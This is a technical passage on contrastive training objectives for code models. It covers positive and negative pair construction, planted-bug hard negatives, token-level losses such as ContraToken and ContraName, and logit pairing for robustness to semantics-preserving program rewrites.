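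Even the dead-code operator may change what a program does. It copies an assignment from the function and gives the copy's variables new, unused names. As Liu and colleagues describe it, `total = total + x` could become `a = a + b`, which reads two variables that have no value. Their operators for comments can also change meaning. They delete a word, swap two words or repeat one, and deleting "not" can reverse what the comment says.

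Liu and colleagues justify deletion as a guard against overfitting, and they report that every operator made their encoder more robust. Their justification is plausible when the task is to find similar programs, since a program with one line missing still closely resembles the original. Deletion is harder to defend when the task is to find bugs, because a bug is often a missing line.

An experiment with sentences shows how much wrong pairs can harm training. Gao and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had written, for each given sentence, one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. They trained an encoder three times, using a different one of these types as the positives each time, with about 314,000 pairs. It scored 84.9 on the sentence-similarity test with the true sentences, 82.9 with the uncertain ones and 77.6 with the false ones. Treating contradictions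 as equal was therefore worse than using SimCSE's dropout pairs, which need no annotators and had scored 82.5, although it did not make the vectors useless. The damage is probably smaller for ContraBERT, because most of its copies are much better matches than a contradiction.

### Copies that end up among the negatives

The opposite mistake is the false negative, where two equivalent items are treated as different. The false negative can be a different solution to the same problem or another copy of the same function in the batch. Ordinary InfoNCE allows each anchor only one positive, so it pushes any other copy away from the anchor.

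He and colleagues illustrate this with a batch of four source functions, [A, B, C, A]. Each comes with a transformed copy, which makes eight programs. Suppose that the first copy of A has new variable names and the second has a reversed `if`. The positives should then be:

| Position | Program | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 3, 4, 7 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 1 | B | 5 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |
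| 2 | C | 6 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| 3 | A | 0, 4, 7 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 4 | A, renamed | 0, 3, 7 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 5 | B, transformed | 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 6 | C, transformed | 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| 7 | A, reversed `if` | 0, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

Every A has three positives. InfoNCE would give position 0 only one positive, position 4, and would count positions 3 and 7 as negatives.

This matters most when training is going well. Suppose all four As have reached the same vector and B and C are far away, as invariance requires. For position 0, the InfoNCE denominator contains three equal terms, from positions 3, 4 and 7, so the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. The only way to lower it further is to move positions 3 and 7 away, which would break up a group that was already correct.

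Supervised contrastive loss fixes this by allowing several positives per anchor. Let P(i) be the set of positives of program i, |P(i)| their number, and zᵢ the program's vector. In the notation of InfoNCE, the loss for anchor i is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(s(zᵢ, z_p)/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(s(zᵢ, z_j)/τ) ],

and the total is the average over all anchors that have at least one positive. The fraction is the same as before, with all other programs in the denominator. The difference is that the loss computes it once for each positive and averages the logarithms. If every program has exactly one positive, the formula reduces to InfoNCE.

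When the four As coincide, this loss is also log 3, but now that is practically the lowest value it can reach. Let P_ip be the share of positive p in the denominator. The derivative with respect to its similarity is

∂Lᵢ/∂s(zᵢ, z_p) = −(1/|P(i)| − P_ip)/τ.

With three positives that each have a share of one third, the bracket is zero and there is nothing left to pull or push.

The sum over positives needs to be outside the logarithm. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* compared this version with one that adds up the fractions first and then takes a single logarithm. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, accuracy was 78.7% with the sum outside and 67.4% with it inside. The formulas suggest this is because the loss with the sum inside is already close to its minimum when one positive is near and all negatives are far, however distant the other positives are. For example, with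 two positives at similarities 0.9 and 0.5, no negatives close enough to matter and a temperature of 0.1, the pull on the more distant positive is practically zero with the sum inside and 4.8 with it outside. With the sum outside, training continues until the two similarities are equal. For code, the more distant positive is likely to be the copy that looks least like the original, which is the one training is meant to teach the model to match.

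To fill in the table automatically, the training program needs a record of which copies share a source. He and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. They apply it to the source code before any rewriting, keep the first 8 bytes and drop the sign. Every copy gets this number as its identifier, and two programs are positives if their identifiers match. This lets several machines train at once without a shared list. Among a million different functions, the chance that any two get the same identifier is about one in 18 million.

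Programs that behave the same get different identifiers unless they were copied from the same text. Training therefore pushes apart the representations of two students' solutions to the same exercise, and even those of two versions of a function that differed only by a single space before the rewriting. Ding and colleagues accept these false negatives because, they argue, a random batch from millions of programs will rarely contain two that do the same thing.

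By the same reasoning, copies of one function would rarely be in the same batch by chance either. If a corpus had 500,000 functions with four transformed copies each, and batches of 256 were drawn at random from the resulting two million pairs, only about one batch in twenty would contain two entries from the same function. But InvPT deliberately puts different kinds of positives for an anchor into the same batch, so this happens often and plain InfoNCE would be a poor choice. How much the table of positives helps in practice is unknown, because He and colleagues never trained the same encoder with plain InfoNCE.

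### Easy positives

InvPT mixes hard and easy positives. The hard ones are rewritten programs. A program with all its variables renamed may share few words with the original, so the encoder can only match the two by their structure. The easy ones are two copies of the same program, each with a different random 15% of its tokens masked. He et al. took this idea from SimCSE's dropout pairs.

Encoding the same sentence twice with different dropout gives a pair that cannot teach invariance to rewriting, but whose members certainly mean the same thing. SimCSE's results suggest that this certainty can matter more than variety. Gao and colleagues also trained an encoder on five million paraphrases made by machine translation, and it scored 78.7, lower than the encoder trained with dropout alone. The dropout score was highest when 10% of the network was switched off, and fell to about 71 with either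 no dropout or half the network switched off.

For code, easy positives seem to help a little. When He and colleagues trained with rewrites only, performance on untransformed test programs fell by roughly 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. They trained each version only once, so the drop could partly be chance, though it appeared on all four test sets.

### Hard negatives

Most negatives are too easy, because an encoder can separate them from the anchor by their vocabulary. A hard negative looks almost the same as the anchor but behaves differently. For example, changing `==` to `!=` in the largest-divisor function alters one character and makes it return 14 for 15. An encoder that relies on surface text will place this version closer to the original than it places a correct copy with new names and a while-loop.

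*Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (Ding, Buratti and colleagues, 2021) makes such negatives by planting small bugs modelled on known types of security flaw. Its method, DISCO, changes a comparison such as `<` to `≤`, uses a data type that is too small, removes a check, or replaces a variable with another that is available at the same point. CONCORD, which followed it, uses a similar list. Removing a condition check makes a negative in CONCORD, whereas ContraBERT's random deletion can remove the same line and produce a positive. Renaming a variable everywhere makes a positive, but replacing one use of it with a different variable makes a negative, so the encoder has to learn to ignore the names themselves while tracking where each variable is used.

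CONCORD adds the planted bugs to InfoNCE's denominator. In a batch of N programs, let zₙ⁺ be the vector of program n's correct copy and zₙ⁻ that of its buggy copy. The loss for an anchor z with correct copy z⁺ is

L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₙ ( exp(s(z, zₙ⁺)/τ) + exp(s(z, zₙ⁻)/τ) ) ].

With N = 512, as in CONCORD, each anchor has 1,023 negatives, only one of which is its own buggy copy. But at CONCORD's temperature of 0.05, nearly all of the gradient that separates the anchor from its negatives comes from the buggy copy once training has spread out the unrelated programs.

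Ding and colleagues tested the effect on 10,000 functions that the encoder had not seen in training, making a correct and a buggy copy of each. They measured how similar each kind of copy was to the original on average, and how often the correct copy was the nearest of all 20,000 copies. GraphCodeBERT is a model related to CodeBERT that also receives information about how values flow between variables.

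| Encoder | Correct copy | Buggy copy | Unrelated program | Correct copy is nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 12.1% |
| CodeBERT with CONCORD | 0.955 | 0.258 | 0.029 | 97.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.905 | 0.972 | 0.729 | 9.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT with CONCORD | 0.957 | 0.227 | 0.022 | 97.6% |

Before this training, both encoders placed the buggy copy closer to the original than the correct one was. With training, CodeBERT became far better at finding the correct copy, although that copy's similarity to the original fell from 0.993 to 0.955.

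This test favours CONCORD because the same rules made the copies for training and testing. When Ding and colleagues trained CONCORD on DISCO's copies instead of its own, the nearest program was the correct copy only 64.4% of the time, down from 95.7%. They attribute the drop to DISCO's unnatural names, such as `VAR_0`. But DISCO's correct copies only rename things and move declarations, while CONCORD's also rewrite loops and conditions, so the test probably also included rewrites that the encoder had not seen in training.

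The gain was smaller on ordinary tasks. Ding and colleagues trained another version with SimCSE's dropout pairs and random negatives, without any rewrites or planted bugs. CONCORD scored 91.5 at finding solutions to the same problem in one collection of programs, compared with 88.5 for the dropout version. Both scored 86.5 on a second collection. On three tests of bug detection, CONCORD's F1 score, which combines missed bugs and false alarms, was higher by 0, 0.1 and 2.0 points. None of these tests contains transformed programs, so they provide little evidence about invariance. The comparison also doesn't show how much the planted bugs contribute as hard negatives, because the dropout version lacks the rewrites too. Gao and colleagues tested hard negatives more cleanly, on sentences. When they added the contradictions from their dataset as hard negatives, the similarity score rose from 84.9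 to 86.2.

Some planted bugs don't change what the program does. In a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 1, replacing `i < n` with `i != n` makes no difference as long as n is not negative. DISCO's rules allow this replacement. The supposed hard negative is then a false negative, and because it lies very close to the anchor, the loss pushes it away most strongly. DISCO and CONCORD both acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a real bug in every case, and neither reports how often the planted change has no effect.

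### How many copies, and how heavily rewritten

A method also has to settle how much to change at once. InvPT applies one rewrite per copy, and CONCORD applies one or several. Zhang and colleagues draw up to two transformations from *ReCode* at random and apply them one after the other,

x̃ = T₂(T₁(x)),

so a copy may have both a new variable name and a split line. They transform 25% of the training examples. In plain data augmentation, the copy takes the place of the original. In a variant called batch augmentation, the original stays and the copy joins it, so that copies make up 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the enlarged batch.

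Random drawing gives some classes more weight than others. Function-name changes were much rarer in this training data than the other classes, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why their larger models gained little robustness to them.

Transformed copies are a bigger problem for generative models than for encoders, because a generative model learns to produce whatever text it trains on. Copies with dead code and typos can teach it to write both. Zhang and colleagues therefore label every token when they make a pair. In a copy with a renamed variable and an inserted dead line, they label each occurrence of the new name as a context-sensitive change, the tokens of the dead line as context-free changes, and the rest as unchanged. The unchanged tokens also show which positions in the two versions correspond, even when one version is longer.

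## Which hidden states to compare in a model that generates code

A contrastive loss needs one vector from each version of a program. In an encoder, this can be the hidden state of a marker token that summarizes the input, but a generative model has no such token. It computes a separate hidden state for every token at every layer. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, an early generative model for English, has 12 layers and so computes 3,072 hidden states for a text of 256 tokens.

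Each hidden state depends only on the current token and those before it, so the two versions have identical hidden states up to the first change, whatever the model has learned. After that, their positions may no longer line up. If a transformation inserts one token near the start of a function, the tenth token of the original becomes the eleventh of the copy, and comparing hidden states at the same position compares different tokens.

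### Layer, position and projection head

A loss on last-layer states directly affects the states from which the output layer computes the model's predictions. A loss at a lower layer trains only that layer and the ones beneath it, so the layers above can still respond to any remaining difference between the compared states.

In code models, choosing a middle layer to get vectors that are better spread out gains little. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) gives the average cosine similarity between random pairs of inputs at each layer of three models. Even at the layer where this was lowest, it was 0.74 for CodeLlama and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which are both generative, and 0.94 for the encoder StarEncoder.

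When hidden states are crowded in this way, contrastive training starts mostly by moving unrelated programs apart. Suppose a transformed copy has a similarity of 0.99 to its original, and 500 unrelated programs have a similarity of 0.84. At a temperature of 0.05, each negative adds about 5% as much to the loss's denominator as the positive does, so together the negatives add about 25 times as much. The positive's share is only 3.9% and the loss is about 3.3, although the two versions are almost identical. The positive's similarity can rise by only 0.01, so nearly all the early improvement has to come from lowering the similarity of the negatives.

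The next choice is between the hidden state at a single position, called the *readout position*, and an average over all positions. The readout position affects results in models that follow instructions. The last position is a natural choice for a prompt with a definite end, because its hidden state depends on the entire input. But training data for code often has no definite end, since it consists of whole files or chunks of files, and the last token may close an arbitrary line.

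Averaging the hidden states avoids choosing a single position, but it mixes states computed from one token with states computed from hundreds. It also gives little weight to changes late in the prompt. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the renamed variable first appears at the 91st, the first 90 states are identical in both versions and only ten can differ. The two averages will be very similar even if the new name makes the model's output worse. By contrast, a new function name in the first line can alter almost every state.

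Averaged hidden states may also reflect a program's length. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* measured the rank correlation between the length of programs in each programming language and how close that language's vectors were to those for English. Its magnitude reached 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.88 in CodeLlama. Between pairs of programming languages, the correlation with length was weaker, at 0.24 to 0.49. This suggests that a model could partly recognise positives by their length, because a transformed copy is usually about as long as its original, unlike most other programs in the batch. However, these figures don't describe two versions of one program.

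Finally, a method can apply the loss to the hidden states themselves or, like SimCLR, to the output of a projection head. A head could let a code generator's hidden states keep information about variable names, but the head could also learn to discard the differences between inputs and leave the model as sensitive to them as before. The losses below compare hidden states directly.

### Spreading out the states of one text

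Token-level losses for generative models grew out of work on repetitive text. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, noticed that GPT-2's last-layer states for the tokens of one sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95, and argued that this makes the model repeat itself. Their method, SimCTG, pushes the states of a text of n tokens apart with the loss

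L = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} max(0, ρ − s(hᵢ, hᵢ) + s(hᵢ, hⱼ)),

where hᵢ is the state of token i and ρ is a fixed margin. Since s(hᵢ, hᵢ) is always 1, a pair of tokens costs nothing once its similarity is below 1 − ρ. With a margin of 0.5, a pair at 0.95 costs 0.45 and a pair at 0.4 costs nothing. The loss contains no second version of the text, so it can't teach invariance to a transformation.

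The loss alone also changed the model's output very little. When the model always chose the most probable next token, 67% of the two-word sequences in its text were repeats after training with the loss, compared with 69% after ordinary training. Su and colleagues reduced this to 4% by combining the loss with a new decoding rule, which penalises a candidate token if its state resembles that of an earlier token. With the same rule, 44% were still repeats after ordinary training.

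*CONTRACLM* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the margin with InfoNCE and added a second loss for whole sequences. Both losses use two vectors for each item, and each vector is the anchor once, as in SimCLR. In the token loss, the items are the tokens of one text, so a token's negatives are the other tokens in that text. In the sequence loss, the items are the texts in a batch.

Jain and colleagues wanted better separated representations. They were not trying to make models robust to transformations, and their positives make this clear. For GPT-2, they used dropout pairs, as in SimCSE. For CodeGen, a family of open code generators whose original training used no dropout, they took a plain copy of each vector as its positive. The copy has similarity 1 to the anchor no matter what the model does. Each negative also appears twice, so the loss for an anchor reduces to

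log( 1 + 2 Σ_{k≠j} exp((s(hⱼ, h_k) − 1)/τ) ),

where hⱼ is the anchor and the sum runs over the other original vectors. This expression only pushes.

Researchers disagreed about whether large models need this push. Su and Collier reported in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) that crowding occurs only in the small and medium versions of English GPT-2. Jain and colleagues agreed that GPT-2's vectors are well spread at 774 million parameters and above, but found that CodeGen's vectors are crowded at every size. The 2026 measurements on CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder suggest that code models still have the problem.

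Contrastive training seems to help most when the vectors are used for search. Jain and colleagues averaged CodeGen's last-layer states and used them to search for programs that solve the same problem. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. Ordinary further training gave 6.3, the sequence loss 7.0, the token loss 8.4, and the two losses together also 8.4. The evidence that contrastive training helps with writing code is weaker. CodeGen solved 13.4% of HumanEval's problems after ordinary further training and 14.6% with both losses, while neither loss alone made a clear difference. The gain is about two of the benchmark's 164 problems, and each model was trained only once.

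One surprising result from the tests on English, relevant to invariance, is that a loss on single tokens improved the comparison of whole sentences more than a loss on the sentences themselves. The average scores on seven tests of sentence similarity were 37.0 with the sequence loss, 42.0 with the token loss and 45.3 with both. One pair of sentences illustrates the benefit of using both losses. The first sentence had a woman "stabbing" a potato with a fork, and the second had her "puncturing" it. Human judges ranked this pair 40th by similarity, while GPT-2 ranked it 501st with the sequence loss alone and 251st with both losses.

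### From whole programs to single tokens

Zhang and colleagues used both of ContraCLM's scales, but took the second vector in each positive pair from a transformed copy of the program. They also added a third loss for the names of variables and functions.

| Loss | Vector | Positive | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraSeq | Average of a program's last-layer states | The average for the program's other version | The averages for all other programs in the batch, in both versions |
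| ContraToken | State at an unchanged token | The state at the same token in the other version | The states at all other unchanged tokens of that program, in both versions |
| ContraName | State at one use of a name | Other uses of that name in the same version | Uses of other names in the same version |

The first two losses are built from g(x, y, B), the InfoNCE loss for anchor x and positive y, with all other vectors in the set B as negatives.

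ContraSeq applies this to averages. For a batch of b programs, let hⱼ be the average for program j and h̃ⱼ the average for its transformed copy. Then

L_Seq = Σⱼ [ g(hⱼ, h̃ⱼ, B) + g(h̃ⱼ, hⱼ, B) ],

where B holds all 2b averages. Each version is the anchor once. With four programs, there are eight averages, and each anchor has one positive and six negatives.

This loss barely improved robustness in the early test of code generators. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for doubting it. First, the number of negatives depends on the batch size, and large batches are hard to use with large models. Second, an average is too coarse for a model that has to predict a token from every prefix. If one state moves by some amount and another moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, the average that ContraSeq compares stays the same, but the model's predictions at both positions may be different.

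### Lining up versions of different length

ContraToken compares states one by one, so it first has to work out which positions correspond. The token labels provide the answer: U for unchanged, F for a context-free change and S for a context-sensitive one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two rows of letters:

- Original: A C D E F G H C I
- Transformed: A B X D E F Y X Z Z

Two changes are context-free. One inserts B, and the other replaces G H with Y. Two more are context-sensitive. One replaces every C with X, as if renaming a variable, and the other replaces I with the two tokens Z Z. The pieces line up as follows, with positions numbered from 0.

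| Original | Transformed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A (0) | A (0) | U |
| nothing | B (1) | F |
| C (1) | X (2) | S |
| D E F (2 to 4) | D E F (3 to 5) | U |
| G H (5 and 6) | Y (6) | F |
| C (7) | X (7) | S |
| I (8) | Z Z (8 and 9) | S |

Reading down the columns gives one sequence of labels, or mask, for each version:

- Original: U S U U U F F S S
- Transformed: U F S U U U F S S S

An unchanged stretch always has the same length in both versions, so the two masks contain the same number of Us, in the same order. The Us are at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 in the original and at 0, 3, 4 and 5 in the copy. Pairing them gives the matches (0,0), (2,3), (3,4) and (4,5). The second C and its X are both at position 7, but ContraToken leaves them out because their label is S.

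Let uᵢ and ũᵢ be the positions of the i-th unchanged token in the two versions, and let H hold the states at all of these positions, eight in the example. The loss for one program is

L_Tok = Σᵢ [ g(h_{uᵢ}, h̃_{ũᵢ}, H) + g(h̃_{ũᵢ}, h_{uᵢ}, H) ].

If the anchor is the state at D in the original, where the model has read A C D, the positive is the state at D in the copy, where it has read A B X D. The six negatives are the states at A, E and F in both versions. The loss therefore trains the model to disregard the inserted B and the new name X once it reaches D, while still distinguishing D from its neighbours. The model learns no invariance from the match (0,0), because both prefixes consist only of A and, without dropout, the two states are identical.

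Because the negatives come from the same program, ContraToken doesn't need a large batch. A snippet with 500 unchanged tokens gives each anchor 998 negatives. Many of these negatives are questionable, though. In a Python class, `self` usually has a dot after it, so the model should make much the same prediction at each occurrence, yet ContraToken treats the hidden states at different occurrences as negatives for one another. These states should differ somewhat, since their prefixes do, but the loss has no set distance at which it stops pushing them apart.

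### Matched states with different next tokens

ContraToken also has a problem when a transformation renames a variable. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it follows from their definitions. In the largest-divisor function, the original contains `if n % i` and the renamed copy contains `if n % b`. The `%` token is unchanged, so ContraToken treats its two hidden states as a positive pair and pulls them together. But the model uses those states to predict the next token, which must be `i` in one version and `b` in the other.

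A short calculation gives the size of the conflict. Let h and h̃ be the last-layer states at `%` in the original and the copy. The output layer scores each token t by multiplying the state by a vector w(t) learned for that token. If d = w(i) − w(b), then d·h is how far `i` leads `b` in the original, measured as the difference between their log-probabilities (any constant offset in the output layer cancels out below). Suppose that the correct name should lead by m in both versions:

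d·h = m and d·h̃ = −m.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d·(h − h̃) = 2m, and therefore

‖h − h̃‖ ≥ 2m/‖d‖.

The two states must stay at least that far apart. If they were identical, m would be 0 and the model could only guess between the two names.

How much this matters depends on the lengths of the vectors, because ContraToken compares only their directions. If both states have length R, the largest similarity that still allows a lead of m is

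s = 1 − 2m²/(R²‖d‖²).

For the model to favour the correct name by 19 to 1, m has to be log 19, or about 2.94. The similarity can then be as high as 0.995 if R‖d‖ is 60, so the conflict is slight, but it can't exceed 0.83 if R‖d‖ is 10. InfoNCE also softens the conflict because it almost stops pulling the two states together once the positive is clearly nearer than every negative. A similarity of 0.83 may therefore be enough if the other tokens' states are far away.

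The conflict is also limited to a few positions. From `for` to the final `return i`, the loop has 17 unchanged tokens, counting each word, number and symbol separately and ignoring line breaks. Three of them, `for`, `%` and `return`, come immediately before the renamed variable. The text up to and including `for` is the same in both versions, so the model's states there are the same and it can't predict which name will follow. The conflict arises at `%` and `return`, where equivariance requires the model to reuse the new name.

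This problem does not arise in the row of letters. The unchanged F comes before G in the original and before Y in the copy, but Y is a context-free change, and the ordinary loss can skip such tokens so that the model never has to learn to produce them. The two states at F can then become equal. For context-free transformations in general, ContraToken's goal is consistent with what the model should predict.

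Zhang and colleagues also apply logit pairing to the same unchanged tokens, and this avoids the conflict. Logit pairing compares the two versions' predictions of an unchanged token, each made from the prefix before it. In the example, it compares the predictions of `%` after `n`, and those of `==` after `i` or `b`. It does not train the model to predict `i` and `b` with equal probability after `%`.

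The same shift would work for a contrastive loss, which would match the states immediately before unchanged tokens rather than the states at those tokens. The pair at `%` would drop out, and the states at `i` and `b` would become a pair, since the next token is `==` in both cases. Matching states at the last layer should not erase the names, because later positions attend only to the output of lower layers. Zhang and colleagues do not report trying this version. The ContraToken version they tested slightly lowered the average robust pass rate, but it did so for context-free transformations too, so the conflict over names cannot be the whole explanation.

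### Comparing uses of the same name

ContraName compares the hidden states at variable and function names within each version, not across the two versions. States at occurrences of the same name are positives, and states at different names are negatives. If a name consists of several tokens, ContraName averages their states.

In the row of letters, the two Cs form one group and I another. Writing hₖ for the state at position k, the groups are

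- Original: {h₁, h₇} and {h₈}
- Transformed: {h̃₂, h̃₇} and {(h̃₈ + h̃₉)/2}

The last group has a single member because Z Z is one name made of two tokens. For a version x with groups G₁ to G_K, and with G for all their members together, the loss is

L_Name(x) = −log [ Σₖ Σ_{h,h′∈Gₖ} exp(s(h, h′)/τ) / Σ_{h,h′∈G} exp(s(h, h′)/τ) ].

Zhang and colleagues compute this loss for the original and the copy, then add the two. In the largest-divisor function, the original's loss pulls the hidden states for the uses of `i` together and separates them from those for `n`. The copy's loss does the same with `b` and `n`. No term contains both `i` and `b`, and none involves the state at `%`, so the conflict over the next name disappears. The negatives are also more reliable than ContraToken's, because different names in a program refer to different things.

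ContraName also creates a conflict, though a milder one. The three uses of `i` in the loop are followed by `in`, `==` and the end of the line. If the loss acts on the last layer, it pulls together three states that have to predict different tokens. The conflict would be smaller at a lower layer, because later layers could still add the information each prediction needs. Zhang and colleagues specify the last layer only for ContraSeq, though ContraCLM uses it for both its token-level and sequence-level losses.

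The formula also pulls states of the same name together only weakly. It adds up all the groups before taking the logarithm, which worked less well on images in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. It also counts each state's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Suppose the two Cs have similarity 0.8 to each other and 0.6 to I, and the temperature is 0.05. The loss is about 0.0004, but it would be about 0.04 without the self-comparisons. Dropping them would leave the loss undefined for a program in which every name occurred once, because there would be no positives. With the self-comparisons included, the loss mainly pushes apart names whose states are very close and does little to bring together distant uses of the same name.

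Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ContraName is designed for renamed variables and functions and cannot handle context-sensitive transformations in general, though they think it could be adapted to the names of people and places in ordinary text. It also does not directly train the model to ignore a synonym in the docstring or dead code. Even for renaming, it encourages the model to keep names distinct but does not ensure that the model uses the right one. A model could separate `b` from `n` perfectly in the renamed prompt and still end the function with `return i`.

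## Combining the contrastive term with the rest of training

A contrastive loss cannot train a generative model on its own, because none of its terms depends on which token comes next. For example, applying the same rotation to every last-layer hidden state would leave all cosine similarities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. But it would change the output layer's scores for the tokens, and the model would write nonsense. The ordinary language-modelling loss prevents this by penalizing the model when it gives the correct next token a low probability.

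Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, keep the ordinary loss to preserve the model's ability to generate text. Their method, CoIN, trains a model to represent paraphrased instructions alike. InvPT also keeps its encoder's original training task, filling in masked tokens, and averages that loss over the two versions x and x̃ of a program:

L = ½ [ L_MLM(x) + L_MLM(x̃) ] + α L_con,

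where L_con is the contrastive loss and α is its weight.

### Keeping typos and dead code out of the output

With the ordinary loss alone, a generative model also learns to write the typos and dead code in its transformed copies. Here is the largest-divisor loop with two dead lines:

```python
    for i in reversed(range(n)):
        if False:
            return n
        if n % i == 0:
            return i
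```

The ordinary loss is low only if the model gives high probability to every token in this text, including those of `if False:`.

Zhang and colleagues solve this with a masked loss, which uses the token labels from the pairing step. If mᵢ is the label of token i, the loss is

L(x, m) = −Σ_{i: mᵢ ≠ F} log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

so it skips every token that belongs to a context-free change. (Masked language modelling hides tokens from the model. This mask only removes them from the loss.) The dead lines remain in the input, and the model still has to predict `if n % i == 0:` after reading them. It learns to cope with dead code without learning to produce it. In the copy A B X D E F Y X Z Z, the loss covers eight of the ten tokens and skips B and Y.

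Tokens with the label S stay in the loss because the model has to learn to reuse a new name. But if a transformation renames `i` to a random string, the loss also trains the model to write that string at its first occurrence, in the loop header, where nothing earlier makes it likely. Leaving only the first occurrence out of the loss would avoid this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report trying it.

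CoIN doesn't need such a mask. Its ordinary loss covers only the answer to an instruction, so it doesn't train the model to write the paraphrased instruction.

### Training on copies without comparing them

For a batch of b programs, the loss for plain data augmentation, in which copies replace some originals, is

L_DA = Σⱼ [ aⱼ L(x̃ⱼ) + (1 − aⱼ) L(xⱼ) ],

where aⱼ is 1 with probability p (25% in CodeFort) and 0 otherwise. Batch augmentation keeps the loss for every original and adds the masked loss for the copies:

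L_BA = Σⱼ [ L(xⱼ) + aⱼ L(x̃ⱼ, m̃ⱼ) ].

*Augment your batch* (Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2019) proposed batch augmentation to speed up training and help networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues suspected it might also improve robustness.

Both methods train the model to predict the correct next token after a transformed prefix, which a contrastive loss does not do. In the renamed copy, the correct token after `if n %` is `b`, so the model learns equivariance directly from the training data. However, neither method compares the model's predictions on the two versions. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 95% in the original and 40% in the copy. With batch augmentation, the loss contains a penalty of 0.05 for the original and 0.92 for the copy, but no penalty for the difference between the two probabilities.

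### Matching the predictions themselves

Logit pairing penalises that gap. Logits are the scores that the output layer gives to the tokens, before the model converts them into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced the method for image classifiers and penalised the distance between the logits for two pictures. Zhang and colleagues compare probabilities instead, at the unchanged tokens. Let pᵢ be the model's probabilities just before the i-th unchanged token in the original, and p̃ᵢ those just before the same token in the copy. The loss for one program is

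L_LP = Σᵢ D_KL(p̃ᵢ ‖ pᵢ), with D_KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σ_t p̃(t) log( p̃(t)/p(t) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the original gives 95% probability to `%` and 5% to one alternative, while the copy gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 1.14.

Unlike a contrastive loss, logit pairing constrains the probabilities directly, but it doesn't make them correct. If the model gives the right token a probability of 5% on both versions of the input, and its probabilities for all the other tokens also match, the divergence is zero. Logit pairing therefore has to be combined with the ordinary loss, just as a contrastive loss does.

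Zhang and colleagues move only the copy's predictions towards the original's. They also tried moving both sets of predictions towards each other, and restricting the loss to tokens that the model already predicted correctly, which avoids copying the original's mistakes. The average robust pass rate, the share of problems still solved under the worst of ten transformed prompts, differed by less than 0.3 points across the four combinations.

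Results on images are a reason for some caution. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet with logit pairing under attacks designed to fool the classifier, compared with 3.9% for training on attacked images without it. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, then reduced the accuracy with logit pairing to 0.6% using their own attack.

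Kannan and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that pairing random pictures made classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers quite robust. They suspected this worked by keeping the logits small. A gain from logit pairing is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned which inputs are equivalent. Training on deliberately mismatched pairs of programs would test this, but Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

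They also designed a version for renamed variables and functions. It hides a random 10% of the uses of names from the model's attention, so that later positions cannot read them. Let dᵢ and d̃ᵢ be the predictions for the original and the copy with these names hidden. The loss is

L_ND = Σᵢ [ D_KL(dᵢ ‖ pᵢ) + D_KL(d̃ᵢ ‖ p̃ᵢ) ].

For example, if the `i` in the loop header is hidden, the model should still give `%` the same probability after `if n`. Unlike the contrastive losses, this limits how much a prediction can depend on a single use of a name. Since the sum covers only unchanged tokens, it doesn't train the model to predict the names. It also compares each version only with itself, so the model can still make different predictions for the original and the copy.

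### Why a weight of 1000 can be weaker than a weight of 1

The published settings differ greatly, above all in the weight of the contrastive term.

| Method | Temperature | Weight of the contrastive loss | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFort, by Zhang and colleagues | 0.05 | None; all losses added up | 512 for the smallest model, 256 for the others |
| InvPT, by He and colleagues | 0.1 | 1 | 256 |
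| CoIN, by Yan and colleagues | 0.05 | 1000, as a stated maximum | 64 |
| CoIN, as reproduced by Sadrieh and Štefánik in 2026 | 0.05 | 1000 | 256 |

These weights are not comparable, because the gradient that updates the model also depends on τ and P⁺, which is again the positive's share. With a weight of λ, the pull on the positive is λ(1 − P⁺)/τ. This is 2 when λ = 1, τ = 0.1 and P⁺ = 0.8, and also when λ = 1000, τ = 0.05 and P⁺ = 0.9999. If P⁺ were 0.99999 in the second case, the pull would be only 0.2, despite the larger weight. Yan and colleagues chose their large weight because they saw the contrastive loss become very small late in training.

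The balance between the losses also depends on whether each one sums or averages its terms. In CodeFort's formulas, the ordinary loss is a sum over tokens, so a 500-token program with an average loss of 1 per token has a loss of 500. ContraSeq contributes two terms per program. If a batch contains 128 pairs and the model cannot tell any of the programs apart, these two terms total 2 log 255, or about 11. ContraToken contributes up to 1,000 terms for the same program. Without weights, ContraSeq therefore makes up about 2% of the total loss, and ContraToken makes up far more.

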